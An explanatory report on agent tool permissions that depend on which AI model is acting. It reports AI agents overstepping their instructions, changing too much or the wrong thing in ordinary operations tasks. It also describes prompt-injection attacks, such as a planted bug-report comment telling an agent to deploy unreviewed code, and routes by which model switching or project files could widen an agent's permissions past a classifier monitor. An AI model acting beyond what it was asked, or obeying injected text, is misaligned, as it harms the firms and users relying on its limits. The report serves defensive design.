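# Granting tool permissions according to which AI model is acting

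## Models, agents and tool permissions

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, giving it instructions, memory and tools. The tools let the agent do things such as edit files, run commands on a computer, send messages or move money. Agent software therefore has permission settings that determine which actions the agent may take by itself, which a person must approve first, and which it may not take. Many permissions depend only on the action. A model-based permission also depends on which model is acting, so one model may run commands unattended while another must wait for approval or cannot use the tool.

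Rules that grant permissions by model respond to the problem that people who have to approve every step soon stop reading what they approve. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards institute on identity for agents, compares this to a known attack on logins, in which criminals send approval requests until the tired user accepts one. A firm that has watched one model deploy software for months without an accident will want to stop requiring approval for that model, but has no reason yet to do the same for others. Whether it should depends on what counts as the same model and how the software can tell which model is acting.

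### One tool call, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, builds each request to the model, reads the reply, carries out the actions it calls for, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) catalogues thirty decisions that harness builders face and treats everything the model returns as "a request, not a decision".

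For example, a firm's coding agent might have three tools: one reads files, one runs commands, and one deploys code to production, where customers use it. An engineer asks the agent to fix a bug. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each tool. After the model has read the relevant files and changed a line, its next reply contains a structured block, which is the tool call. In Anthropic's format, described in *Handle tool calls*, the block holds an identifier for the call, the tool's name and the tool's input, here the command that starts the firm's tests. The command has not run yet, because, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "the model never runs anything on its own".

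The call now reaches the permission gate, the code that allows a tool call, refuses it or sends it for approval. *Agentao* (2026), a description of another harness, writes the gate as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T stands for the tools, A for the arguments a call can carry, Σ for the session's current state, and P for the policy in force. If the decision is ALLOW, the harness runs the command immediately. If it is PROMPT, the harness shows the command to a person and waits for a response. If it is DENY, the harness does not run the command and returns a substitute result, so the model can account for the refusal in its next reply. After a command runs, the harness returns the output to the model, which then makes another call or writes a closing message.

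The firm's policy uses all three outcomes. The gate allows file reads and the test command, refuses any command that deletes backups, and requires an engineer's approval for other commands and every deployment. One line makes an exception by letting "Model A, version 2" deploy without approval.

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). CyberScoop reported that, under the guidance, a person should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Deploying to production would plausibly count as high-impact. The firm's exception is therefore a large one, and it needs strong reasons for removing human approval where a mistake could do the most harm.

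Such gates normally work without trusting the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness checks refusal rules first, then rules that require approval, then rules that allow, and the first match applies. A broad refusal therefore overrides a narrow allowance. Instructions in the prompt can change what the model attempts, but not what the harness permits. A model-based permission is less independent of the model. The function above has no separate input for the model, so the harness must supply the model's identity as part of Σ or as a further input, and the outcome can be no more reliable than that identification.

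The gate also covers only the tools that the harness runs. Some providers offer tools, such as web search, that run on the provider's servers, and Anthropic notes that the work is usually complete before the application sees the call. The firm controls those tools mainly by choosing whether to enable them. In the example, all three tools run through the firm's harness.

### What "Model A, version 2" can refer to

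In everyday speech one name covers several things, each of which can change while the others stay as they were.

| Part | What it is | How it can change by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained set of weights, the numbers learned in training, together with the code that runs them | Someone trains the weights further or compresses them |
| Label | The name under which software requests or reports a model | Its owner points it at another model |
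| Provider | The company or server that runs the model and returns its output | The firm moves its traffic to a reseller |
| Harness | The software that builds the prompts, including the standing instructions known as the system prompt, and carries out tool calls | A developer rewrites the system prompt or adds a tool |
| Authority | The person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts | A different employee starts the agent |

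Two different sets of weights are two models, whatever they are called. Conversely, in *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) treat two deployments of the same weights as having one model-level identity, even if they behave differently in context. They distinguish this identity from those of the configured agent, the running process and the delegated authority, and warn that confusing the four leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

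An alias is a label that its owner can point at a different model over time, such as the newest release. A pinned version is a label meant to refer to one fixed release. Both are only text, so a provider can serve a model other than the one the label names. This is called substitution, whether the cause is fraud, cost-cutting or a configuration error. The acting model can also change without substitution. Joshi describes harnesses that switch to a backup model, which may come from another vendor, when the chosen one is overloaded or the account has run out. Some of these harnesses show a notice when they switch but don't mark the replies that follow.

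People tend to credit the model with what the model and the harness did together. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each pairing. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness that added a reviewer, and 82.1% in a harness where it could reach the policy only by searching for it. Another, deepseek-v4.1-flash, showed no detectable harness effect. The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is only suggestive at that sample size (p = 0.07), but the first model's spread is large enough to matter to anyone writing a permission rule. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) makes the same point about task performance: a model that does well in one harness can do much worse in another. A good history for Model A version 2 therefore shows how that model performed in a particular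 harness.

Authority comes from the people an agent acts for, not from its model. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that tasks sharing one model can differ in identity and in the permissions the user has granted. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace authority from the human user through the operator who configures the agent and picks its model, then through the agent and any sub-agents, to the tool. In their account, each handover should narrow the authority and never widen it. An engineer with no right to deploy should not gain one because Model A version 2 happens to be running. The only proper use of the exception in the firm's policy is to waive a further check on an action that someone was already entitled to order.

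### What ordinary access control identifies

Access control distinguishes authentication from authorization. Authentication establishes who is making a request, which in practice often means establishing who holds a certain key. Authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can pass authentication but fail authorization, since a valid token may carry too little authority for the action.

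The common credentials identify a user, a program or a key. An API key, the secret string that many online services accept, is the weakest. NIST points out that it does not prove identity, because any person or service with access to it can use it. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, issues tokens recording that someone gave a program limited rights to a resource. OpenID Connect, built on OAuth, authenticates the person. Workload identity, for which SPIFFE is a leading framework, identifies one running process on one host. This comes closest to identifying the software that runs an agent, but Otsuka and colleagues note that it authenticates "the container and not the content".

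None of these credentials identifies the model that chose the action. Suppose a wrong setting makes the firm's harness call Model B instead of Model A. The deployment service still receives a valid token from the right process, started by an engineer with deployment rights, so every ordinary check passes as it would for Model A. A harness can also change models between two calls in one session, but existing schemes, according to *aiAuthZ* (2026), bind identity to a workload, a session, a token or a tool's definition, not to each tool call.

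This gap mattered little for most of the history of computing. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that for sixty years access-control designers assumed that trusted code fixes the set of possible requests. Identifying the program was, in effect, enough to know what it would request. In an agent, the program can stay the same for years while the model selects the requests, so changing the model can change the agent's behavior without changing any identity that the older systems check.

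In survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. With a shared key, the deployment service may be unable to tell the coding agent from any other program using that key, let alone tell which model is acting.

### Attestation, altered weights and injected text

An attestation is a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, of what software or weights a machine has loaded. Authentication can establish who holds a key, but not what the machine is running. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) surveys several related efforts, including a draft standard that would tie an agent's identity to an attestation of its model and policy, anchored in a security chip.

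Those contents can differ from the original release in ways that no label shows. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, which may teach it a firm's coding style or make it less cautious. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, such as four bits per number instead of sixteen, to save memory and money. The rounding leaves most behaviour close to the original, but not necessarily all of it. Strictly speaking, a fine-tuned or quantized copy is a different model. A firm may reasonably decide that a given quantized copy is close enough to share the original's permissions, but it needs separate evidence of how the copy behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers signal material changes to a model, including fine-tuning, to trigger a new attestation.

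Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that leads it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, a comment in a bug report might tell the agent to deploy a branch nobody has reviewed. Wei and Xiong describe it as "data attempting to act as authority". Attestation offers no protection, because the attack leaves the weights unchanged and the machine has still loaded the right model, which is following the wrong instructions. *ClawSafety* (2026) found that how often such attacks succeed depends on the harness as well as the model, so a model's resistance to them can vary between deployments.

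### Four conditions for a sound rule

The gate lets "Model A, version 2" deploy without approval when the name given for the acting model matches the name in the permission rule. This check is sound only if four conditions hold at the time of deployment.

1. **The acting model is Model A version 2.** This fails if the provider substitutes a cheaper model, if an alias has moved to version 3, or if the harness has switched to a backup and still reports the original label.
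2. **It is unaltered.** This fails if someone has fine-tuned or quantized the release and serves the result under the old name. An altered copy is strictly another model, so this condition refines the previous one. It stands separately because a check that distinguishes two releases may miss a small change to one of them.
3. **Its record supports the trust.** A track record is the counted history of what a model did with tools, in tests or in use. Twenty deployments without an accident are compatible with a failure rate that no firm would accept, and a long history of reading files is weak evidence about deployments.
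4. **The record still applies to this task.** The firm may have gathered it in another harness, on a small internal website, with no hostile text in the data. A payment system that takes in bug reports from strangers is a different task.

The conditions require different kinds of evidence. A technical check can in principle establish identity and integrity, because they are facts about a machine at a given moment. Measuring the strength of the record requires statistics, and deciding whether the record is relevant to a new task requires judgement, which a signature cannot replace. Even with perfect proof that Model A version 2 is running, the firm would be no more certain whether that model should deploy unattended.

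Each condition can also stop being true after the firm has checked it. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation of an agent's credentials, including a change of prompt or model, leaked keys and abnormal patterns of calls. A permission written as only a name has no such trigger, so it stays valid until somebody edits the policy file.

When the harness cannot establish which model produced a call, the gate should treat the call as it would one from an unknown model and require an engineer's approval. If Model A version 2 did produce the call, the engineer spends a few minutes approving a deployment that needed no approval. That is a much smaller harm than letting another model send unreviewed code to customers on the strength of version 2's history.

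## How permission rules that name a model work

The firm's exception for Model A version 2 is invented, but several agent products have similar rules. In Claude Code, the acting model helps determine whether a person or an automated check reviews the agent's actions. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often use through chat apps, the model can determine which tools the agent has. Moltis, a similar program, sets its rules by provider and applies them to all of that provider's models.

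### Auto mode in Claude Code

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks a person before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead. Only some models can use auto mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists different ones depending on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Models that can use auto mode |
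|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API and Claude Platform on AWS (September 2026) | Opus 4.6 or later, Sonnet 4.6 or later, the Fable models |
| Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry and the Claude apps gateway (November 2026) | Opus 4.7 or later, Sonnet 5 or later, Haiku 5.5, the Fable models |

Older models, including Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, cannot use auto mode anywhere. The lists of supported models have grown since launch, when auto mode worked with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode reached the cloud providers on 30 May 2026, at first only for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and only for users who turned it on with a special setting. Haiku 5.5 joined the cloud list some time between September and November.

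A session whose model is not on the list starts in Manual mode. Recent versions of Claude Code otherwise start interactive sessions in auto mode by default, so the choice of model can determine whether a user who has configured nothing sees approval prompts. In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt, so in Manual mode Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or script has approved it in advance.

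In *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock*, the blogger emi (2026) describes a September test with two models. With Sonnet 4.6, pressing the key that cycles through permission modes never reached auto mode. After emi switched to Opus 4.8 inside Claude Code, auto mode appeared in the cycle.

Claude Code still checks the actions of a model on the list. It first applies the allow, ask and deny rules that the user or organization has written. It then lets through read-only actions and most edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. When auto mode starts, Claude Code also suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every shell command, because they would let actions skip the classifier. By default the classifier blocks many kinds of action, including deployments to production, though a user can clear many of these blocks by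 naming the action and what makes it dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. For the firm, auto mode would replace an engineer's approval of many routine commands, but an engineer would still normally have to ask for a deployment. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for either list. The lists are hard to read as judgements about which models behave well enough, because Sonnet 4.6 qualifies on Anthropic's own API but not on Bedrock, and nothing suggests that it behaves worse there. The classifier may be part of the reason. It normally runs on Sonnet 5 whatever model the user has chosen, but in September, sessions on Sonnet 4.6 also used Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, so the same model proposed the actions and reviewed them. Anthropic may have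 wanted to support only some of these combinations on other companies' clouds. This explanation is a guess, and a firm should not treat a place on either list as evidence of a model's track record.

### A worked example from OpenClaw

OpenClaw's setting `tools.byProvider` takes tools away from an agent when a particular provider or model drives it. A key in the setting is either a provider, such as `anthropic`, or a provider and a model joined by a slash, such as `openai/gpt-5.4`. The example in OpenClaw's *Configuration* has three parts:

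- The base profile, the set of tools from which every agent starts, is `coding`. It includes tools for editing files, running commands, searching the web and managing sessions.
- The entry for `anthropic` sets the profile `minimal`, which has only a session-status tool and some maintenance functions.
- The entry for `openai/gpt-5.4` has an allow list with the file tools and `sessions_list`, a tool that lists sessions.

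If an Anthropic model is acting, OpenClaw looks for an entry for that exact model, finds none, and uses the entry for `anthropic` instead. It keeps only the tools that are in both `coding` and `minimal`. The model can check the session's status and, if the owner asks, update or restart OpenClaw, but it cannot read a file.

For GPT-5.4, OpenClaw finds the exact entry, which sets no profile, so the whole `coding` set passes to the next stage. There, the allow list cuts it to five tools: `read`, `write`, `edit`, `apply_patch` and `sessions_list`. GPT-5.4 could therefore rewrite the firm's code but not run the tests.

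GPT-5.5 matches neither entry, so it keeps the full `coding` profile, including the tool that runs commands. So does a small open model running on the user's own server. The example therefore gives more tools to the models it doesn't name than to the ones it does.

The lookup code in OpenClaw (2026), as it stood in April, stops at the first match, so an entry for a model replaces the entry for its provider. If an administrator denies `exec`, the command tool, to `openai` and separately denies the browser to `openai/gpt-5.4`, GPT-5.4 loses the browser but keeps `exec`. If the harness supplies no provider name, the lookup returns nothing, so this layer imposes no restriction.

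OpenClaw applies `byProvider` as part of a longer sequence. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* lists the stages in order: the base profile, the provider profile, the global allow and deny lists, the provider's lists, the agent's own lists, the agent's lists for that provider, the sandbox policy, and the policy for subagents (helper agents that an agent starts). Each stage can remove tools but cannot restore one that an earlier stage removed.

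These stages filter tools by name. OpenClaw's *sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that denying the file-writing tools to an agent that still has `exec` does not make it read-only, because shell commands can write files too. To stop a weaker model from changing anything, an administrator must also deny it `exec`.

Some rules that name a model have little to do with trust or safety. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Configuration* showed a list of models that could use `apply_patch`, an editing tool, with GPT-5.5 as the example. The current documentation uses the phrase "compatible models" for the same tool, which suggests that the list is based on whether a model can use the tool properly.

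### Rules that narrow and rules that widen

Moltis also applies its policy in layers. Its *Tool Policy* lists six: global, provider, agent preset, type of chat, sender and sandbox. Each layer can have an allow list and a deny list. Once any layer denies a tool, no later layer can restore it. A non-empty allow list replaces the allow list from the layer before. If the resulting allow list is empty, the agent can use every tool that no layer has denied.

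A provider rule in Moltis can therefore widen access. Suppose the firm's global allow list has the tools for reading files and running tests, and the entry for Model A's provider lists those two plus the deployment tool. Requests through that provider can also use the deployment tool, while requests through any other provider keep the global list.

OpenClaw's `byProvider` cannot express this. Later stages only remove tools, so the firm would have to put the deployment tool in the base policy and then write an entry for every other provider or model to remove it. The lookup has no catch-all key for "everything else", so any newly connected model would have permission to deploy until someone restricted it.

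When later rules can only narrow permissions, an administrator can read the base policy and know that nothing later will exceed it. In Moltis, the administrator must read every layer, because an agent preset's allow list replaces the provider's. A preset that includes the deployment tool would have that tool even on a provider whose own list left it out. A provider restriction that must still apply after the later layers should be written as a denial.

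Moltis applies a ceiling before any of the layers, which limits the damage from a mistaken allow list. Guests and people in shared chat rooms get no tools by default, and an allow list alone cannot change that. This combination seems better than either pure design because the operator sets an outer limit that no rule can exceed, and rules within that limit can widen access for particular models.

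The provider layer is too coarse for the firm's purpose, however. Its entry would give the deployment tool to every model the provider serves, including version 3 of Model A and any cheaper models. Moltis's agent presets are more exact because they can name both a model and a list of tools. In the documentation's example, a `researcher` preset pairs a dated Claude Haiku release with tools for reading and searching. But the preset doesn't make the tools depend on the model, so if someone changes the model, the list of tools stays the same.

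### A model that no rule names

When a model is unlisted, Claude Code falls back to asking a person. OpenClaw applies its base policy without further restrictions, and Moltis does the same with its global policy. The safety of this second approach depends on what that policy allows. In OpenClaw's example, the base policy is the `coding` profile, which gives an unlisted model access to a shell.

New models arrive often, and an administrator can write rules only for models that already exist, so the default applies to the models the firm has the least evidence about. For a powerful tool, the default should be to refuse access or require approval, with exceptions for named models. A rule that can only remove permissions suits a firm that trusts most models with a harmless tool but has found one that misuses it.

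### When the gate checks the model

A gate can look up the acting model when a session starts, when the harness prepares a run, or each time the model requests an action. Moltis merges a provider's layer into the policy when it routes a request through that provider. OpenClaw works out the tools for a run before it sends the prompt, and stops there if an explicit allow list leaves the agent with no tools. Claude Code's documented fallback to Manual mode applies when a session starts, but emi's test shows that a later switch can also make auto mode available.

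Suppose the firm's session starts on Model A, and the harness switches it to Model B an hour later. A gate that checked the model only at the start would keep applying Model A's permissions to Model B's actions. The opposite error, keeping a weak model's restrictions after switching to a trusted one, causes only some inconvenience.

Checking at every call closes this gap, and comparing two names takes almost no time. Keeping track of which model made each call is harder. The harness must label each tool call with the model that produced it and use that label to decide whether to allow the call, even if the session has since switched to another model. The harness may also have to change the list of tools it describes to the model, or the new model will keep requesting tools it isn't allowed to use.

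Even a permission check made at every call can come too early. Harnesses often let other scripts modify a tool call before it runs, so the action that runs may differ from the one that was checked. OpenClaw has a separate deployment-wide policy that does not depend on the model. Its check at execution comes after those scripts, so they cannot turn a permitted request into a prohibited one. Model-based permissions also need to be checked after those scripts run.

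### What subagents inherit

A subagent may run on a different model from its parent, so a firm that trusts Model A with a tool has to decide whether Model B can also use it when Model A delegates work to Model B.

In Claude Code, many subagents use the model the session is using when they start, but a subagent's definition can name another. Auto mode also covers subagents. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, checks its actions under the same rules as the parent's, and reviews its work at the end before the parent reads the report. Claude Code ignores any permission mode set in the subagent's definition. Anthropic describes no further check of the subagent's model against the list of models that can use auto mode. If there is none, a subagent could work in auto mode on an older model that couldn't run a session in that mode, with the classifier as the main safeguard.

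By default, an OpenClaw subagent cannot have tools that its parent lacked, and it loses several administrative tools whatever its model. *Sub-agent tool policy* describes one exception, for an agent that takes in requests and must not run commands itself but hands programming work to a separate coding agent. An operator can name the coding agent as a permitted target, which lifts the first agent's own denials for the handover. Restrictions set for a provider and the coding agent's own policy still apply.

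The second approach fits the principle from the previous section that each handover should narrow authority. A subagent may do without approval only what both its own model and its parent's model could do without approval. Model B therefore gains no permissions when Model A starts it, and it cannot start a helper on Model A to deploy without approval. A firm might want to allow Model B to use a helper this way, and would then need an explicit grant of the kind OpenClaw offers.

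### How a rule recognises a name

All of these rules compare text, and how they compare it can matter as much as what they permit. OpenClaw's lookup ignores case but otherwise requires an exact match. Claude Code matches more loosely in a separate setting, `availableModels`, which administrators use to restrict the models that users may select. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, an entry can be a family such as `sonnet`, the beginning of a model ID such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, or a complete ID that includes a date.

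An entry that gives the beginning of a model ID also matches longer IDs that add another segment. For example, `claude-opus-5` allows Opus 5 and, once Claude Code supports it, Opus 5.5. An administrator who adds this entry after testing Opus 5 therefore also approves Opus 5.5, which may not have existed at the time.

Anthropic added two settings to prevent this. When `availableModelsMatch` is set to `"exact"`, each model ID in the list permits only the version it names. `deniedModels` blocks particular models even if the list would admit them, and an entry for Opus 5.5 covers dated and provider-specific spellings of its ID. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.283 ignore both settings, so an administrator who relies on them must also require that version or later.

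Exact matching has the opposite problem of missing models that it should catch. According to a comment in OpenClaw's code, a rule that made some models follow stricter instructions about finishing their work recognised `gpt-5.4` but not `openai/gpt-5.4`, so users who had written the longer form got the looser default without warning. A related flaw affected the tool policy itself. Until version 2026.4.25, part of OpenClaw could compare the policy with an alternative name for a provider instead of the provider's canonical identity. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53809* (2026) rates this flaw as low in severity.

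When a rule fails to match a model it should cover, the failure is more dangerous if the rule removes a tool than if it grants one. A model that misses a grant has to request permission, so somebody notices, but a model that misses a restriction keeps the tool and nothing appears to be wrong. When a rule matches too many models, a grant is more dangerous, because the extra models get the tool without anyone noticing. Grants should therefore match as narrowly as possible and restrictions as broadly as possible. Anthropic's two settings behave this way when an administrator uses them together.

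### The comparison with AppLocker

AppLocker, a Windows feature that controls which programs may run, can identify a program by its path, its publisher or a hash of its file. Each of these methods has a counterpart in the rules for models.

| AppLocker rule | What it trusts | Counterpart for a model | What can change without breaking the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Whatever is in a given folder | The label | The model behind the label |
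| Publisher | Software that a given company has signed | The vendor, perhaps with a minimum version | Any new release from that vendor |
| File hash | One exact file | A hash of the weights | Nothing in the weights |

A path rule is easy to write and keeps working after updates, but anyone who can write to the folder can put a different program in it. A publisher rule can cover everything a company signs, or only one product from a certain version upward. Auto mode's "Opus 4.7 or later" has the second form. A hash rule matches only a file's exact contents, so an administrator must add a new hash after every update.

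A model rule that names a vendor gives weaker assurance than a Windows publisher rule. Windows checks a digital signature that covers the program file, whereas OpenClaw matches `anthropic` against a name in its own configuration, without any signature from Anthropic. The vendor rule is therefore more like a path rule, which identifies a program by its folder.

Exact matching of model IDs has a similar weakness because it compares only names, yet the administrator must still edit the list for every release, as with a hash rule. A firm that runs an open model on its own servers can hash the weights before loading them. If the model is hosted, the firm never has the weights and would need the provider, or the provider's hardware, to confirm which model is running.

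AppLocker also has a stricter default than OpenClaw's provider rules. Once an administrator creates a rule for a type of file, Windows blocks every file of that type that no rule allows, including unfamiliar ones.

### Choosing the model becomes a privilege

If permissions depend on the model, whoever selects the model also selects the permissions. In most harnesses, model selection began as a choice about cost and quality, and the controls on it were designed for that purpose.

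Docker's agent software has an optional set of tools that let an agent change its own model. According to Docker's *Model Picker Tool*, `change_model` switches to a model on a configured list and `revert_model` returns to the default. The switch takes effect at the next model request, even in the middle of a task. Docker recommends the feature for saving money by using a cheap model for simple questions and a more expensive one for hard problems. The documentation does not present the feature as a permission control, and it does not control permissions on its own.

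It would become one if the firm combined it with a model-based permission. Let P(m) be the set of actions that the gate lets model m take without approval, and let S be the set of models that the agent can select, including the one it starts on. There are two cases:

- If the gate checks the model at every call, the session as a whole can take any action in the union of P(m) over all m in S.
- If the gate checks only at the start, when model m₀ is running, the session can take only the actions in P(m₀), but every model in S can take them.

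The second case is clearly a fault, because Model B can use a permission that the firm gave to Model A. The first is more debatable. If Model B may not deploy and switches to Model A, the model that the firm trusts chooses the next action. But Model A then works from a conversation that Model B wrote, which may already contain a plan to deploy or hostile text that Model B failed to recognise. The firm gathered Model A's record in sessions that Model A had conducted from the beginning, so the record may not cover a switch in the middle of a task.

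The firm could put only models with equal permissions on the agent's list, so that the agent gains no permissions by switching. If it needs to list models with different permissions, it should require a person to approve any switch to a model with more permissions, because text that can persuade an agent to deploy can also persuade it to change models first.

In Claude Code, a command during the session, a launch option, an environment variable or a settings file can also set the model, and the settings file may be one stored with the project. Claude Code ignores a project file's setting for auto mode, but the same file can set the model, and auto mode is now the usual default for interactive sessions on a listed model. A project file could therefore turn on auto mode indirectly by switching a user from an unlisted model to a listed one. Claude Code shows at startup which file set the model.

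Organizations can control model switches with a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point. In Claude Code, a PreModelSwitch hook runs before a requested switch takes effect, and it can block the switch or ask the user to confirm it. If Claude Code cannot determine which of these hooks the organization's managed plugins supply, for example because a plugin failed to load, it blocks the switch. The firm could use such a hook to prevent any switch to Model A in a session that already contains bug reports from strangers.

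These hooks cover switches that someone requests. Claude Code can also change models by itself, for instance when it falls back to another model. The `availableModels` list controls those changes, because Claude Code drops fallback models that are not on it. The list therefore limits S, and an administrator who keeps it short also limits what any sequence of switches can achieve.

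## How much models differ when they use tools

A permission rule that names models takes work to maintain, so it is worth having only if models behave differently enough with the same tools. A model may follow instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection), or it may do more than its user asked with no attacker present. Researchers have measured both kinds of failure, and in some tests models differ greatly. But their ranking often changes with the harness, the task or how the tester counts failures.

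### A commissioned test of Claude Code and Codex

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios against models in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts.

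| Model | Harness and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, average | Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Auto-review (an automatic reviewer) | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

With no reviewer in either harness, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Anthropic's models. Codex's reviewer cut the success rate against Sol by more than two thirds, but it was still far higher than the rate against the Claude models with no reviewer. If these figures are taken at face value, the choice of model affected the success rate more than the permission mode did.

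There are several reasons to treat this comparison with some caution. Anthropic paid for it, and it pits Anthropic's models against those of its main competitor. The testers tuned the attacks to Claude Opus 4.7, not to any model in the results. It is hard to say which company this favours. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work best on other Claude models, but Anthropic may also have trained the newer ones to resist whatever worked on Opus 4.7. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, and browser tasks were where OpenAI's models did worst. The Claude models ran only in Claude Code and Sol ran only in Codex, so the gap may partly reflect the harness. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

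In OpenAI's own tests, attacks hidden in tools and outside content succeeded much less often against Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the success rate was 3.77% against Sol. Against two other models in the GPT-5.6 family, Terra and Luna, it was 3.32% and 2.94%. Sol's published rates are now about 4%, 6% and 19%, depending on the attacks and the safeguards. The differences within the family are too small to justify separate permissions.

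### Public attack competitions

Public competitions test more models against more attackers, though model developers often help sponsor the competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and produced more than 62,000 policy violations. For a selected set of these attacks, the success rate approached 100% against most models within ten queries. These results gave firms in 2025 little reason to trust one model's resistance much more than another's.

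The next competition showed clearer differences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. The organizers hid the models' names, so participants could not choose targets by reputation. The rates probably overstate how often one attempt would succeed in practice, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which real attackers usually can't.

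Real attackers can also try again, so for an agent that reads bug reports from strangers, the relevant figure is the success rate over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate of a single try. At 100 tries, a rate of 0.5% becomes 39% and a rate of 8.5% becomes more than 99.9%, so a seventeenfold difference shrinks to less than threefold. Attempts are not independent, but tests of repeated attacks show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of very strong attacks by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition. The attacks broke Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

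General ability was a poor guide to how well models resisted attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak correlation (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The model's family and training seemed to matter more. Results also varied with the kind of tool. Attacks on Gemini worked 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% when it called ordinary tools. A firm therefore needs to check results for the tools it plans to grant.

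In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 valid multi-step attacks in a browser, while the older Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gave way to 6% to 7% of single-step attacks that tried to make them stop work. The newer models still resisted when the researchers stripped down the prompt, which suggests that the resistance comes from the weights rather than the instructions. This supports setting permissions by model, though 140 attacks without a failure do not establish that the failure rate is zero.

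A model's settings can also matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Cisco tests in which multi-turn attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% of the time with it on. The attacks used conversation to wear down the model's refusals and did not involve tools, so the results are only weak direct evidence about permissions. But they suggest that a rule should specify the reasoning mode as well as the model if the harness lets users change it.

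These figures go out of date quickly. Gray Swan now repeats its competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds from late 2025 to August 2026, as well as a public bug bounty for attacks on agent harnesses in commercial use. So a firm can look for results on the models it runs now instead of relying on those for Opus 4.5.

### Overstepping without an attacker

Models also exceed their instructions on ordinary work. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Many versions left it unclear what the agent should change or how far it should go. The agents could act without approval, and a program checked afterwards whether they had changed the wrong thing or too much.

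In OpenCode, an open-source harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 overstepped in 27.9% of runs, Codex-5.1-mini in 32.2% and DeepSeek-v4 in 46.3%. Changing the harness made almost no difference. Haiku overstepped in 27.0% of runs in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in 32.6% of runs in Codex. These figures would seem to support a rule that gives Haiku more freedom than DeepSeek-v4.

But DeepSeek-v4 also completed the most tasks safely, 36.8% compared with Haiku's 19.8% in the same harness. It acted in 83% of runs and asked the user a question in only 1.7%, while Haiku asked in 38.3%. Among the runs in which they acted, DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in about 56% and Haiku in about 58%. The two were about equally bad at choosing the right action and differed mainly in how readily they asked. That difference still matters for permissions, because a model that asks involves a person even when no rule requires it.

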